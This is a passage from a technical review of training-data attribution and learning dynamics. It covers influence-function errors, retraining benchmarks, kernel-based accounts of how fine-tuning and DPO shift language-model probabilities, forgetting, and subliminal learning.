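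Influence functions can be wrong even if the kernel is frozen and training has converged. They use the training residual of $c$, but the exact change in the prediction has the leave-one-out residual in its place. Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-Parameterized Regime*, show that removing $c$ changes the loss on $a$ by

$$\alpha_{ac}\,r_a\,r_c^{-}+\tfrac12\alpha_{ac}^2\,(r_c^{-})^2,\qquad \alpha_{ac}=\bigl[k_a^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\bigr]_c,$$

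where $k_a$ contains the kernel values between $a$ and the training examples, and $r_c^{-}$ is the residual of $c$ after training without it. The first term resembles the pairwise kernel term, with two residuals multiplied by a measure of similarity. But $\alpha_{ac}$ now accounts for all other training examples, which partly make up for the loss of $c$.

In the case with two training examples, the training residual is 3/8 of the leave-one-out residual, so the influence function underestimates both changes by 62.5%. A weaker penalty makes the underestimate worse. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model fits every training example perfectly and the estimates shrink to zero, even though removing an example still has a large effect.

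Zhang and Zhang prove that the relative error is at least about $\lambda_{\min}/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda)$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. In the example, this bound is 50%. Their numerical tests with $\lambda$ between 1/16 and 16 agreed well with the bound. The bound explains an earlier finding by Basu, Pope and Feizi that influence functions for neural networks are often wrong and depend heavily on regularization.

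Zhang and Zhang also find that influence functions are more accurate for training examples in dense regions of the data. This makes sense because an example with many near neighbours has low leverage. It has little effect on its own prediction, so its training residual is close to its leave-one-out residual.

Dorseuil and colleagues also consider taking one Newton step from the trained weights, using the gradient and Hessian of the objective without $c$. This avoids the underestimate in the frozen-kernel case. If the objective is quadratic, the step reaches the new minimum exactly.

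### Testing the closed form on real networks

Zhang and Zhang compared the exact frozen-kernel formula with retraining on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used networks with one hidden layer, trained only that layer's incoming weights, and penalized movement away from the starting weights. For each removed training example, they compared the predicted change in test loss with the change measured by retraining.

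| Hidden neurons | MNIST, Pearson | MNIST, Spearman | CIFAR-10, Pearson | CIFAR-10, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.977 | 0.934 | 0.968 | 0.858 |
| 20,000 | 0.980 | 0.953 | 0.981 | 0.867 |
| 40,000 | 0.987 | 0.957 | 0.990 | 0.915 |
| 80,000 | 0.993 | 0.973 | 0.996 | 0.961 |

Pearson correlation measures how well the values follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only their order. Both improve as the network gets wider, as the theory predicts. The theorem behind the formula requires a width that grows with the eighth power of the number of training examples, but the formula can be accurate for much narrower networks.

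These conditions favour the formula, because the width and the penalty both keep the kernel close to its starting value. The plots for the widest network also cover only the 40 most influential training examples, whose effects are easiest to distinguish from noise. The results support the formula when the kernel barely changes during training, but don't show that it works for ordinary deep networks.

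In *Generalization Through the Lens of Leave-One-Out Error*, Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022) used the same closed form to estimate a network's average test error instead of the effects of individual examples. Their estimate reproduced several known patterns in the kernel regime, including worse generalization with random labels. This is weaker evidence about effects between particular examples, because an average can be accurate even if many individual predictions are wrong.

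### Retraining benchmarks and their noise

Two training runs on the same data give different losses if their random seeds differ. Removing one example from a large dataset may change the loss by much less than changing the seed does. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) therefore cautions that better agreement with leave-one-out retraining doesn't guarantee that a method finds the relevant training examples more reliably.

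*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) models each measured effect as the true average effect plus retraining noise, averaged over $R$ runs. Let $\sigma_F$ be the standard deviation of the true effects across removed sets and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ that of the noise in one run. If a method's scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with the true effects and the noise is independent of the scores, the correlation measured over many removals is about

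$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/(R\,\sigma_F^2)}} .$$

If the noise is three times as large as the true effects, a perfect method would reach a correlation of only 0.32 with one retraining per removal, but 0.92 with 50. Correlations from benchmarks with different amounts of noise are therefore hard to compare.

Measuring the effect of a single example accurately takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) chose 50 of 1,024 text sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and trained one model on all the data and one without each chosen sequence. It repeated this with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 runs in total. Runs with the same seed shared starting weights and batch order, which removes much of the noise from the comparison. *LoRIF* also chose the sequences before computing any scores, so the test didn't favour examples with large predicted effects.

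Removing examples in groups produces larger effects and needs fewer runs than removing them one at a time. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) did this for four stretches of a language model's training on web and mathematical text. For each stretch, it removed 48 different sets of 1% of the training blocks and retrained without each set. It then compared the change in loss on eight held-out queries with the sum of the removed blocks' scores, which came from a method that follows the training trajectory. The median correlation was 0.99 in three stretches and 0.86 in the one where the model first began to answer correctly. The correlation was positive for all 32 combinations of query and stretch.

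By the noise formula, a correlation of 0.99 is possible only if the noise variance is at most about 2% of the variance of the true effects. The lower value might occur because the network changes faster while it acquires a skill, but noise or smaller differences between the removed sets could also cause it.

The standard deviation of the effects fell by a factor of 44 from the first stretch to the last, but the loss fell by a factor of about 600. As a share of the remaining loss, the standard deviation therefore rose from 0.08% to about 1.1%.

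In reinforcement learning, removing an example can also change the later training data, because the model learns from its own attempts and would make different ones after a different update. *RL-IF* (2026) measured this in FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. It used 256 retraining runs to estimate the effects of removing single examples, and let the later attempts change.

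| Method | Mean correlation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.538 | 0.165 |
| RL-IF-opt | 0.461 | 0.161 |
| RL-IF-full, which includes changes in later data | 0.687 | 0.041 |

The ordering of the first and last methods is plausible, but the 0.15 gap between them is smaller than TracIn's standard error. The experiment is stronger evidence that summed one-step effects carry some information about the effect of removing a training example than that the fuller method is better.

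These correlations don't show that a method predicts the size of the effects correctly. The influence-function estimates for the two-example kernel model are far too small but exactly proportional to the true changes. If leverage is the same for all examples, an influence function can rank them perfectly and still underestimate every effect by the same factor.

### Litman and Guo's signal channel and reservoir

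The closed form doesn't apply to an ordinary network because the kernel changes during training. Litman and Guo instead describe a training run with operators that add up the changing kernel along the path the run actually takes. Their theory uses continuous-time training and is easiest to state for squared loss.

Let $r(t)$ contain the residuals on all $N$ training examples, and let $E(t)$ be the matrix that turns the starting residuals into those at time $t$, so that $r(t)=E(t)\,r(0)$. With a frozen kernel, $E(t)$ is the matrix exponential from the previous section. Litman and Guo define

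$$W=\int_0^T E(t)^\top K(t)\,E(t)\,dt .$$

The total fall in training loss is $r(0)^\top W r(0)/N^2$. An eigenvector of $W$ with a large eigenvalue is therefore a pattern of residuals that training can reduce quickly. The signal channel is the range of $W$, and the reservoir is the set of patterns that $W$ maps to zero, which training can't reduce.

Suppose the same photograph appears twice in the training set, once with target 1 and once with target 0. The two copies always have the same Jacobian. If one residual is $+1$ and the other $-1$, their gradients cancel and the parameters don't move, so this pattern of residuals is in the reservoir. The network can learn to output the average target, 0.5, but it can't fit both targets.

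Litman and Guo prove that patterns in the reservoir can't change any test prediction either. For a pattern $h$,

$$h^\top W h=\int_0^T\bigl\|J_S(t)^\top E(t)\,h\bigr\|^2dt,$$

where $J_S$ stacks the Jacobians of the training examples. If this is zero, the pattern produces no parameter movement at any time. Test predictions depend on the same parameters, so they can't move either.

The exact result covers less than the name "reservoir" suggests. If the kernel matrix is invertible at any point during the run, the reservoir contains only the zero pattern. Under squared loss, residuals in the reservoir never change, so a network that fits all its noisy labels perfectly can't have left any of the noise there. In these cases, the theory has to rely on patterns with small but positive eigenvalues. Their effect on test predictions is bounded, but the bound includes a factor for how strongly the test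 examples respond, and that factor can be large.

In an experiment with 20% label noise, Litman and Guo found that the signal channel contained corrupted labels as well as correct structure. They argue that training with small batches still favours the correct structure, because consistent effects accumulate faster than random ones. For example, if each step moves a prediction by one unit, 10,000 steps move it 10,000 units when the direction is always the same, but typically only about 100 units when the direction is random each time.

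This argument is strongest when the batches are fresh. When training repeats its data, a mislabelled example pushes in the same direction each time. To cover this case, Litman and Guo assume that replacing two training examples changes the relevant gradients by only order $1/N$. This assumption largely rules out the memorization the theory is supposed to explain.

### What the coupling experiment shows

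Litman and Guo's train-test coupling theorem says that, under squared loss, the movement of the training predictions determines the movement of the test predictions exactly, however much the kernel changes. Let $f_S$ and $f_Q$ be the predictions on the training and test examples, and let $K_{QS}$ contain the kernel blocks between the two groups. Then

$$f_Q(T)-f_Q(0)=A\,\bigl[f_S(T)-f_S(0)\bigr],\qquad A=GD^\dagger,$$

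$$G=\int_0^T K_{QS}(t)\,E(t)\,dt,\qquad D=\int_0^T K(t)\,E(t)\,dt,$$

where $D^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $D$. With a frozen kernel, $A$ becomes $K_{QS}K^\dagger$, the matrix used in kernel regression.

They tested the theorem on a network whose kernel changed substantially. Measured by the operator norm, the kernel's deviation from its starting value peaked at 4.8 times the norm of the starting kernel and settled at 2.4 times that norm. The predicted and actual test movements had a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 0.165. This error means the calculation was only approximate, although Litman and Guo describe the prediction as exact. Finite steps or numerical integration could be responsible. The paper doesn't state the network, dataset or step size, so we can't tell how the error depends on them.

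A more basic limitation is that the predictor uses the answer it is supposed to predict. Computing $G$ requires the Jacobians of the test examples throughout the run, and once we have $G$, we can calculate the test movement directly as $-G\,r(0)/N$, without using the movement of the training predictions. The experiment therefore checks that adding up first-order effects approximately reproduces a completed run, not whether training behaviour can forecast test behaviour.

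It is also trivial that some matrix links the two movements in a single run, since $vu^\top/\|u\|^2$ maps any nonzero training movement $u$ exactly to any test movement $v$. The theorem is stronger because the same $A$ works for every pattern of starting residuals carried along the same path. But actually changing the training labels would change the path and therefore $A$.

Another theorem in the same paper confirms that training behaviour alone doesn't determine how the prediction on a test example changes. Two networks can have identical predictions, losses and Jacobians on the training examples throughout training but change differently on a test example, because the second network has an added term that is zero at every training input and nonzero at the test input. To rule out such cases, Litman and Guo assume that the network varies smoothly between inputs. The resulting guarantee is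 useful mainly for low-dimensional data, where the training examples can cover the space densely.

The theory has the same difficulty with removal as TracIn. Litman and Guo show that replacing a training example changes the test predictions in two ways. The first is the effect of the different starting residual, carried along the original path. The second is the effect of the change in $G$, which occurs because the new example leads training along a different path. We can calculate the first effect from a single run, but calculating the second exactly requires the other run too.

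A more informative experiment would compare $A$ with the frozen-kernel predictor, which uses only Jacobians from the start of training. If the frozen version had a much larger error, the difference would show how much the kernel's change during training matters.

### A large effect can make predictions worse

Even a perfect estimate of how far test predictions move doesn't show whether they improve. Amir gives an exact formula for the change in squared test error over a whole run. Let $e$ contain the test errors at the start, and let $d$ be the amount that training subtracts from the test predictions. Half the squared error falls by

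$$e^\top d-\tfrac12\|d\|^2 .$$

The error therefore decreases only if $d$ points in roughly the same direction as $e$ and isn't too long. If $\omega$ is the angle between them, the conditions are $\cos\omega>0$ and $\|d\|<2\|e\|\cos\omega$. These conditions resemble Amir's limit on the learning rate for one noisy step, but they apply to the combined movement of many steps.

In Amir's simplest example, a single test prediction has an error of 1. Subtracting 1 from the prediction removes the error and lowers the risk by 1/2. Adding 1, a change of the same size, doubles the error and raises the risk by 3/2.

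The same problem occurs in the kernel model with two training examples. Before training, the prediction for example 2 is 0, which is already correct. Training only on example 1 raises that prediction to 1/3 and the loss on example 2 to 1/18, so example 1 has a clear but entirely harmful effect on example 2.

The result also depends on which test examples are used. Amir proves that the same training run can generalize well under one test distribution and poorly under another. An attribution score computed for one validation set may therefore have the wrong sign for another, even if it perfectly predicts the effect of retraining on the first.

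## Observed effects between examples in language-model fine-tuning

Retraining a large language model many times is rarely practical, but recording the probabilities it assigns to a fixed set of answers during training takes little compute. Ren and Sutherland (2024) recorded these probabilities in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* and used the one-step formula to explain how they changed. Their version of the formula has a third factor because it tracks the probabilities of all possible outputs instead of the loss on one target.

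### The three-factor formula

A language model computes one logit for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Let $z_a$ be the logits on the observed example and $q_a$ the probabilities. The log-probability of token $i$ is

$$\log q_{a,i}=z_{a,i}-\log\sum_k e^{z_{a,k}}.$$

Raising logit $j$ slightly changes this by $1-q_{a,j}$ per unit if $i=j$ and by $-q_{a,j}$ otherwise. These derivatives form the sensitivity matrix $A_a=I-\mathbf 1q_a^\top$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. A gradient step on $c$ shifts the logits on $a$ by about $-\eta K_{ac}r_c$, so

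$$\Delta\log q_a=-\eta\,A_a\,K_{ac}\,r_c+O(\eta^2).$$

The residual and the kernel block have the same roles as before. The new factor, the sensitivity matrix, subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit's change, because raising all logits equally doesn't change the probabilities.

If $y$ is the correct token for $a$, row $y$ of $A_a$ is $-r_a^\top$. The change in the loss on $a$ is therefore $-\eta\,r_a^\top K_{ac}r_c$, as before. The other rows determine how the probabilities of the other tokens change.

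For example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the logits move linearly, and $\eta K_{ac}$ is 0.1 times the identity. The target of $c$ is token 2.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on $c$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Residual of $c$ | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| Probability on $a$ before the step | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Logit change on $a$ | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.02 |
| Predicted change in log-probability | −0.039 | +0.081 | −0.009 |
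| True change in log-probability | −0.0405 | +0.0795 | −0.0105 |
| Probability on $a$ after the step | 0.576 | 0.325 | 0.099 |

The weighted average of the logit changes is −0.011, and subtracting it from each logit change gives the predicted changes. The error is 0.0015 for every token, which is 2% of the predicted change for token 2 but 16% for token 3, which is affected least.

### From one token to a whole response

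The probability of each token in a response depends on the prompt and all earlier tokens. During fine-tuning, the model receives the earlier tokens of the supplied response instead of generating its own, a practice called teacher forcing. A mask prevents it from using later tokens. Each position in the response then acts as a separate classification example, with the preceding text as its input.

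For an updated response of $L$ tokens and an observed response of $M$ tokens, the effects add up to first order:

$$\Delta\log p_a=\eta\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{l=1}^{L} r_{a,m}^\top\,K_{am,cl}\,r_{c,l}+O(\eta^2).$$

Here $p_a$ is the probability of the whole observed response, and $K_{am,cl}$ is the kernel block between position $m$ of $a$ and position $l$ of $c$. The blocks depend on both the prompts and the responses, so the formula can describe how training on one answer affects another answer to the same question.

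The number of blocks grows quickly with response length. Two responses of 100 tokens each have 10,000 blocks. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, therefore analyses only the first token of each response, and even then uses an approximation to save GPU memory.

### Which responses became more likely

Ren and Sutherland first studied supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce supplied answers. They used 5,000 examples from each of two datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, in which every prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected response. The Pythia and Qwen1.5 models they trained had 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For 500 of the training prompts, they measured the log-probability of many responses every 25 updates.

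| Response to a training prompt | Log-probability during fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Preferred response, used for training | Rose throughout |
| Preferred response to a different training prompt | Rose throughout, but more slowly |
| Rejected response, or a ChatGPT rephrasing of the preferred one | Rose slightly, then fell |
| Preferred response to a test prompt, or an unrelated English sentence | Rose slightly, then fell |
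| Preferred response or unrelated sentence with its words shuffled | Fell throughout |

Their explanation is that training on the preferred response also raises the probability of similar responses through the kernel, an effect that weakens as the residuals shrink. But the probabilities of all responses must sum to one, so a more likely preferred response leaves less probability for the others. Shuffled text has little in common with the preferred response, so its probability only falls.

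A single position shows that a rise followed by a fall is possible even if the kernel never changes. Suppose training raises token $i$ in some context, and we observe another token $j$ in the same context. If the kernel block is $k$ times the identity, the log-probability of $j$ changes by

$$\eta k\Bigl(\sum_n q_n^2-q_i-q_j\Bigr).$$

If a third token starts with probability 0.8 and $i$ and $j$ start with 0.1 each, the change is $+0.46\,\eta k$, because the step mainly takes probability from the third token. Once $i$ reaches 0.8 and the other two are at 0.1, the change is $-0.24\,\eta k$. The experiments don't show how much of the observed pattern comes from this sign change and how much from shared features of the texts.

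Similarity in the model also differed from similarity in meaning. Training on a ChatGPT rephrasing raised the probabilities of other ChatGPT-written responses more than those of the human-written responses they were based on. Rephrasings that kept the format of a response but changed its meaning usually had higher probabilities than rephrasings that kept the meaning but changed the format.

### A possible source of hallucinations

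The steady rise in the probability of answers to other training prompts could explain one kind of hallucination after fine-tuning. When the model learns an answer to question B, that answer also becomes more likely after question A, so the model might use phrases or facts from it when answering A. Ren and Sutherland call this explanation hypothetical.

The measurements support the first part of the argument, that the misplaced answers become more likely, but they are weaker evidence that the model would produce those answers. The average log-probability of the complete responses remained far below −100, so the model would almost never generate one in full. It is more plausible that the model would reuse a single phrase, but testing that would require counting such phrases in generated answers before and after fine-tuning.

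### How much of the kernel the experiments measured

Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of an updated example on different observed examples stays fairly stable. They tested this directly only on MNIST, where they computed the kernel blocks between 200 images throughout 1,000 epochs. The blocks changed considerably in size, but after the first few dozen epochs the ranking of which digits affected each other most stayed fairly stable.

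For language models, they inferred a lower bound on the kernel from the observed changes instead. Ignoring the remainder, the three-factor formula implies

$$\frac{\|\Delta\log q_a\|^2}{\|A_a\|^2\,\|r_c\|^2}\le\eta^2\,\|K_{ac}\|^2 .$$

The left side can be computed from the model's predictions alone. It was fairly stable during fine-tuning, which is consistent with a stable kernel but doesn't prove that the kernel is stable. For example, if every entry of a kernel block is the same number, the step changes all logits by the same amount, possibly zero, and the left side is zero however large the block is.

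The bound also can't be used to test the formula's accuracy, because it is calculated from the same changes that the kernel is supposed to explain. Any error from curvature becomes part of the estimated kernel. The language-model experiments therefore test whether the direction of the changes fits the theory, but not whether the first-order term predicts their size.

### Why pushing down an unlikely answer can help the likeliest one

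Preference training trains a model to make some responses more likely and others less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this with pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Let $m$ be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, less the same difference under a fixed reference model. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. Its gradient is $\beta(1-\sigma(\beta m))$ times the difference between two supervised fine-tuning gradients, the one for the preferred response minus the one for the rejected response.

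The subtraction can have a side effect that Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. To see how it works, consider a classifier that has fixed features and trains only its last layer. Pushing down token $y$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z=\gamma\,(q-e_y),$$

where $e_y$ has a one for token $y$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\gamma$ is the learning rate times the squared length of the feature vector. The logit of $y$ falls. Every other logit rises in proportion to that token's probability, so the most likely token gets the largest boost. After the softmax function normalizes the probabilities, another token $i$ gains to first order only if

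$$q_i>\sum_n q_n^2-q_y .$$

If the distribution is concentrated on one token and $y$ is unlikely, that token may be the only one above the threshold. Here are the exact results for a vocabulary of four tokens and $\gamma=1$:

| | Before | After pushing down token 4 | After pushing down token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| Token 2 | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| Token 3 | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
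| Token 4 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down token 4 lowers its probability by less than 0.01 but raises token 1's by about 0.10, and nearly all of that gain comes from tokens 2 and 3. If token 2 were the preferred answer in a similar context, this update would make it less likely. Pushing down token 1 instead raises the probability of every other token, because the threshold is then negative.

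Ren and Sutherland prove that, for any step size in the fixed-feature model, the probability of $y$ always falls and the probability of the most likely other token always rises. The effect on the remaining tokens depends on the distribution. The proof doesn't cover training a whole language model, because that also changes the features.

The preferred response can also cancel the squeezing effect. If both responses have the same context at some position, the two copies of $q$ in their residuals cancel, and only the logits of the preferred and rejected tokens move. Squeezing therefore requires the contexts to differ, as they usually do after the first token where the responses differ.

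### Evidence for squeezing in language models

In the DPO experiments, the log-probabilities of preferred responses, rejected responses and rephrasings of both mostly fell. Rejected responses fell faster than preferred ones, so the model still learned to separate them. Ren and Sutherland then looked at the most likely token at each position of the preferred response. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the preferred response from −130 to −90.

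These results fit the squeezing effect, but the most likely token can change during training. An increase in the second measure therefore shows that the distributions became more concentrated, not that the model kept moving probability to one fixed response.

Log-probabilities can also fall sharply when little probability moves. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.999 and two others have 0.0005 each. Pushing down one of the unlikely tokens with $\gamma=1$ cuts the other unlikely token to about 0.00018, a fall of 1.0 in its log-probability, but the dominant token gains less than 0.001. Over hundreds of tokens, such changes can add up to a large fall in the log-probability of a response the model was already very unlikely to generate.

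Two further comparisons support the explanation. Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the distributions more concentrated, and the log-probabilities then fell faster, as the theory predicts. Training on the rejected responses as well before DPO made them more likely, which weakened both the general fall and the rise of the most likely tokens.

The theory also helps explain why DPO often works better with responses sampled from the model being trained. These responses usually have high probability under the model, so lowering their probability resembles the case in the last column of the table. Responses from people or other models more often have low probability.

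### The curvature account

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute squeezing to curvature. They use the same fixed-feature model but follow the residual $r=q-e_y$ instead of the log-probabilities. When a step pushes $y$ down, the residual changes to

$$r^{+}=(I+\gamma B)\,r+O(\gamma^2),\qquad B=\operatorname{diag}(q)-qq^\top .$$

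The matrix $B$ is the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits. The residual grows fastest along the eigenvectors of $B$ with large eigenvalues, and Luo and colleagues identify this growth as the source of squeezing.

This account complements Ren and Sutherland's. The target doesn't change, so the change in the residual is the change in the probabilities. Multiplying each row of the sensitivity matrix $A$ by the probability of that row's token gives $B$. The curvature equation is therefore the three-factor formula written for probabilities instead of log-probabilities. In the four-token example, both give the same threshold for which tokens gain probability.

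The new equation suggests a way to reduce squeezing. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) computes the gradient at a point slightly shifted from the current parameters, which adds a term that depends on curvature. For a step that lowers a token's probability, the theory predicts that shifting in one direction worsens squeezing and shifting in the opposite direction reduces it. Luo and colleagues confirmed both predictions in a three-class model.

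They also trained GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B on preference data with and without SAM. With SAM, preferred responses became more likely, the probability of rejected responses fell more slowly, and the probability of the most confident responses stopped rising. A change motivated by the curvature equation can therefore reduce the problem in real models, but SAM also changes the training path in other ways, so curvature in the logits may not have been the main cause.

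### Reinforcement learning and images

In their 2024 paper, Ren and Sutherland left reinforcement learning with token-by-token supervision to future work. Ren's 2025 thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends the analysis to group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This method samples several answers to each question, then raises the probability of those with above-average rewards and lowers the probability of the rest. The thesis treats the GRPO update as supervised fine-tuning in which each token has its own learning rate, and this rate is negative for tokens in the worse answers.

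A wrong solution to a maths problem can contain many correct steps, and lowering their probability can also lower the probability of a correct solution that shares them. The thesis gives tokens influence scores to identify those that training should not penalize. It also examines how confidence in correct answers changes after a single update.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, apply the three-factor formula to the average log-probability per token in models that process images and text. They fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL-72B. They attribute unstable preference training to rejected responses that already have very low probability under the model, and argue that these responses have a small loss but can still produce large gradients. Their remedy is to give these responses less weight.

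The argument needs a correction for DPO. When $\sigma(\beta m)$ is 0.99, the loss is 0.010 and the factor $1-\sigma(\beta m)$ in the gradient is 0.01, so both are small. More importantly, $m$ measures change relative to the reference model, so at the start of training it is zero for every pair, and the factor is 0.5 however unlikely the rejected response is. DPO therefore doesn't initially prevent training from pushing down very unlikely responses.

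### Why some training data causes more forgetting

The observed example can also come from a task the model could already do. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL models to solve nine-piece jigsaw puzzles, which the models couldn't do before. They compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on three kinds of data and tested the models on older tasks, including RefCOCO, where a model must locate a described object in an image. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

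| Training | Steps | Puzzles solved | RefCOCO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 90.0 |
| GRPO | 27,360 | 75% | 89.4 |
| Supervised, answers only | 400 | 80% | 32.9 |
| Supervised, reasoning by GPT-4o | 4,100 | 78% | 52.5 |
| Supervised, reasoning by the GRPO-trained model | 3,000 | 81% | 81.4 |

The last three rows use the same training method and hyperparameters, so the differences between them are good evidence that the data matters. The training method may also matter. Supervised fine-tuning on the GRPO-trained model's reasoning still lost 8.6 points on RefCOCO, compared with 0.6 for GRPO, though GRPO also used a learning rate ten times smaller.

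Some of the drop in performance may reflect a change in output format rather than lost knowledge. After training on answers only, the model often gave object locations as a bare list of numbers, like the answer to a puzzle, instead of using the required format. But the pattern also appeared in text-only models. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on a new set of maths problems, its score on the older GSM8K maths test fell from 90.1 to 21.8 with answers only and to 85.8 with GPT-4o's reasoning. With reasoning from the GRPO-trained model, the score was 90.3.

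Zhang, Dong and colleagues explain the differences partly by the size of the kernel blocks between new and old examples. They estimate this size with Ren and Sutherland's lower bound, which was larger for the answers-only data. In the 3-billion-parameter vision model, however, the bound was generally smaller for GPT-4o's reasoning than for the GRPO-trained model's, yet training on GPT-4o's reasoning caused more forgetting. So even if the bound is a good estimate of the kernel's size, that size can't be the whole explanation.

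For this case, they rely on the symmetry of the first-order formula. The original model assigns higher probability to the GRPO-trained model's reasoning than to GPT-4o's. They argue that learning the old knowledge must have made that reasoning more probable, so training on the reasoning should in turn support the old knowledge. This holds only if the relevant kernel terms have kept their sign since pretraining, which the experiments don't measure. The high probability could also come from pretraining examples unrelated to the tested tasks.

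### Forecasting individual forgotten examples

Average scores don't show which examples a model forgets. *What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024) tries to predict them. It fine-tunes a language model for several steps on one example that the model got wrong, then checks which previously correct examples the model now gets wrong. After repeating this for many corrections, it trains a separate forecasting model on some of the corrections and tests it on the rest.

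The pairwise kernel term predicts the change in loss, which alone isn't enough to forecast forgetting, because an example counts as forgotten only if the model's answer changes. Suppose the correct token's logit exceeds the next-highest logit by 0.5 on one old example and by 3 on another. An update that reduces both margins by 1 changes only the first answer. A forecast of forgetting from the kernel would need both the predicted shift in the outputs, $-\eta K_{ac}r_c$, and the current margin.

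A correction's effect on other examples is also harder to predict over several fine-tuning steps, because the corrected example's residual shrinks and the kernel can change between steps. A forecasting model trained on observed forgetting can learn to account for these changes without computing them, but unlike the kernel formula, it needs examples of past corrections.

### Fine-tuning on a single example

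A more direct way to measure effects between pairs is to fine-tune a fresh copy of a model on each example and test it on all the others. In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) first did this with a small convolutional network trained on images of clothes, fine-tuning each copy on one image of a handwritten digit. The effects were roughly symmetric, as the first-order formula predicts for plain gradient steps, and strongest between images of the same digit.

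They also fine-tuned Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, on short statements about invented things. They describe the effects in this experiment as generally asymmetric, although elsewhere in the paper they call them symmetric. The asymmetry alone wouldn't show that gradients behave differently in a language model, because a large step or Adam's rescaling can also make the measured effects asymmetric.

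Any asymmetry didn't follow logic. After training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C", the model was equally likely to produce "A is bigger than C" and "C is bigger than A". It did much better when the same facts were in the prompt. A gradient step can raise the probability of both conclusions because they contain almost the same words, and the kernel formula doesn't require it to favour the valid one. The experiment covers one small model from 2024, so it is mainly of historical interest as a test of what fine-tuning can teach.

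### Subliminal learning

Fine-tuning can transfer abilities even through examples that seem unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. In one of their experiments, a teacher network learns to classify handwritten digits and also has extra outputs that stand for no digit. A student network with the same starting weights learns to copy only these extra outputs on images of random noise, but it also becomes better at recognizing digits.

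Their theorem explains why the first small step can have this effect. Suppose the teacher takes a step of size $\varepsilon$ on example $a$. This changes its outputs on an unrelated input $c$ by about $-\varepsilon K_{ca}r_a$. If the student copies the teacher's outputs on $c$ using squared loss, its residual is

$$r_c=\varepsilon K_{ca}r_a .$$

By the one-step formula, a student step on $c$ then changes the student's loss on $a$ by about

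$$-\eta\,r_a^\top K_{ac}r_c=-\eta\varepsilon\,\|K_{ca}r_a\|^2 .$$

This can't be positive, because the kernel block appears twice and so its sign doesn't matter. For example, with one output and a kernel value of −0.5, the kernel reverses the effect of both the teacher's step and the student's step, and the two reversals cancel. The argument also holds with the extra outputs, because $J_c$ can contain their derivatives while $J_a$ contains the derivatives of the digit outputs.

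The theorem requires shared starting weights, because otherwise the two kernel blocks would come from different networks and their product could have either sign. It guarantees only the direction of the effect, so the improvement may be too small to notice if the kernel block is close to zero.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change. A teacher that moves farther from the shared start gives the student a clearer signal, but the student may recover a smaller share of the change. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) found that the gradient for copying the extra outputs in the digit experiment stayed weakly but consistently aligned with the gradient for recognizing digits throughout training. This alignment contributed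 causally to what the student learned. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses the same experiment with the three-factor formula.

Results from larger models fit the theorem less well. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Subliminal learning appeared reliably with LoRA and an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. It did not appear with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), even at a similarly low training loss, or with full fine-tuning. The theorem describes plain gradient steps, so it would predict at least a small effect with SGD. Its guarantee extends to preconditioned steps only if teacher and student use the same fixed preconditioner, and Adam's preconditioner depends on each model's own gradients. The one-step formula therefore explains how subliminal learning is possible, but not why it is detectable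 with one optimizer and not with another.

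## Methods that act on the kernel terms, and what their results show

The pairwise kernel term depends on the preconditioner and the two examples, so an optimizer can change how training examples affect each other by changing how far each parameter moves. Litman and Guo use this to build an optimizer designed to lower the loss on new data directly. Other researchers keep the optimizer unchanged and use kernel values to choose training examples.

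### A gate for each parameter

Litman and Guo's optimizer chooses its preconditioner to make the off-diagonal agreement as large as possible. With a diagonal preconditioner, the formula derived earlier splits into one contribution per parameter:

$$\Omega_B=\sum_k q_k\,p_k\Bigl(\bar g_k^2-\frac{\sigma_k^2}{b-1}\Bigr).$$

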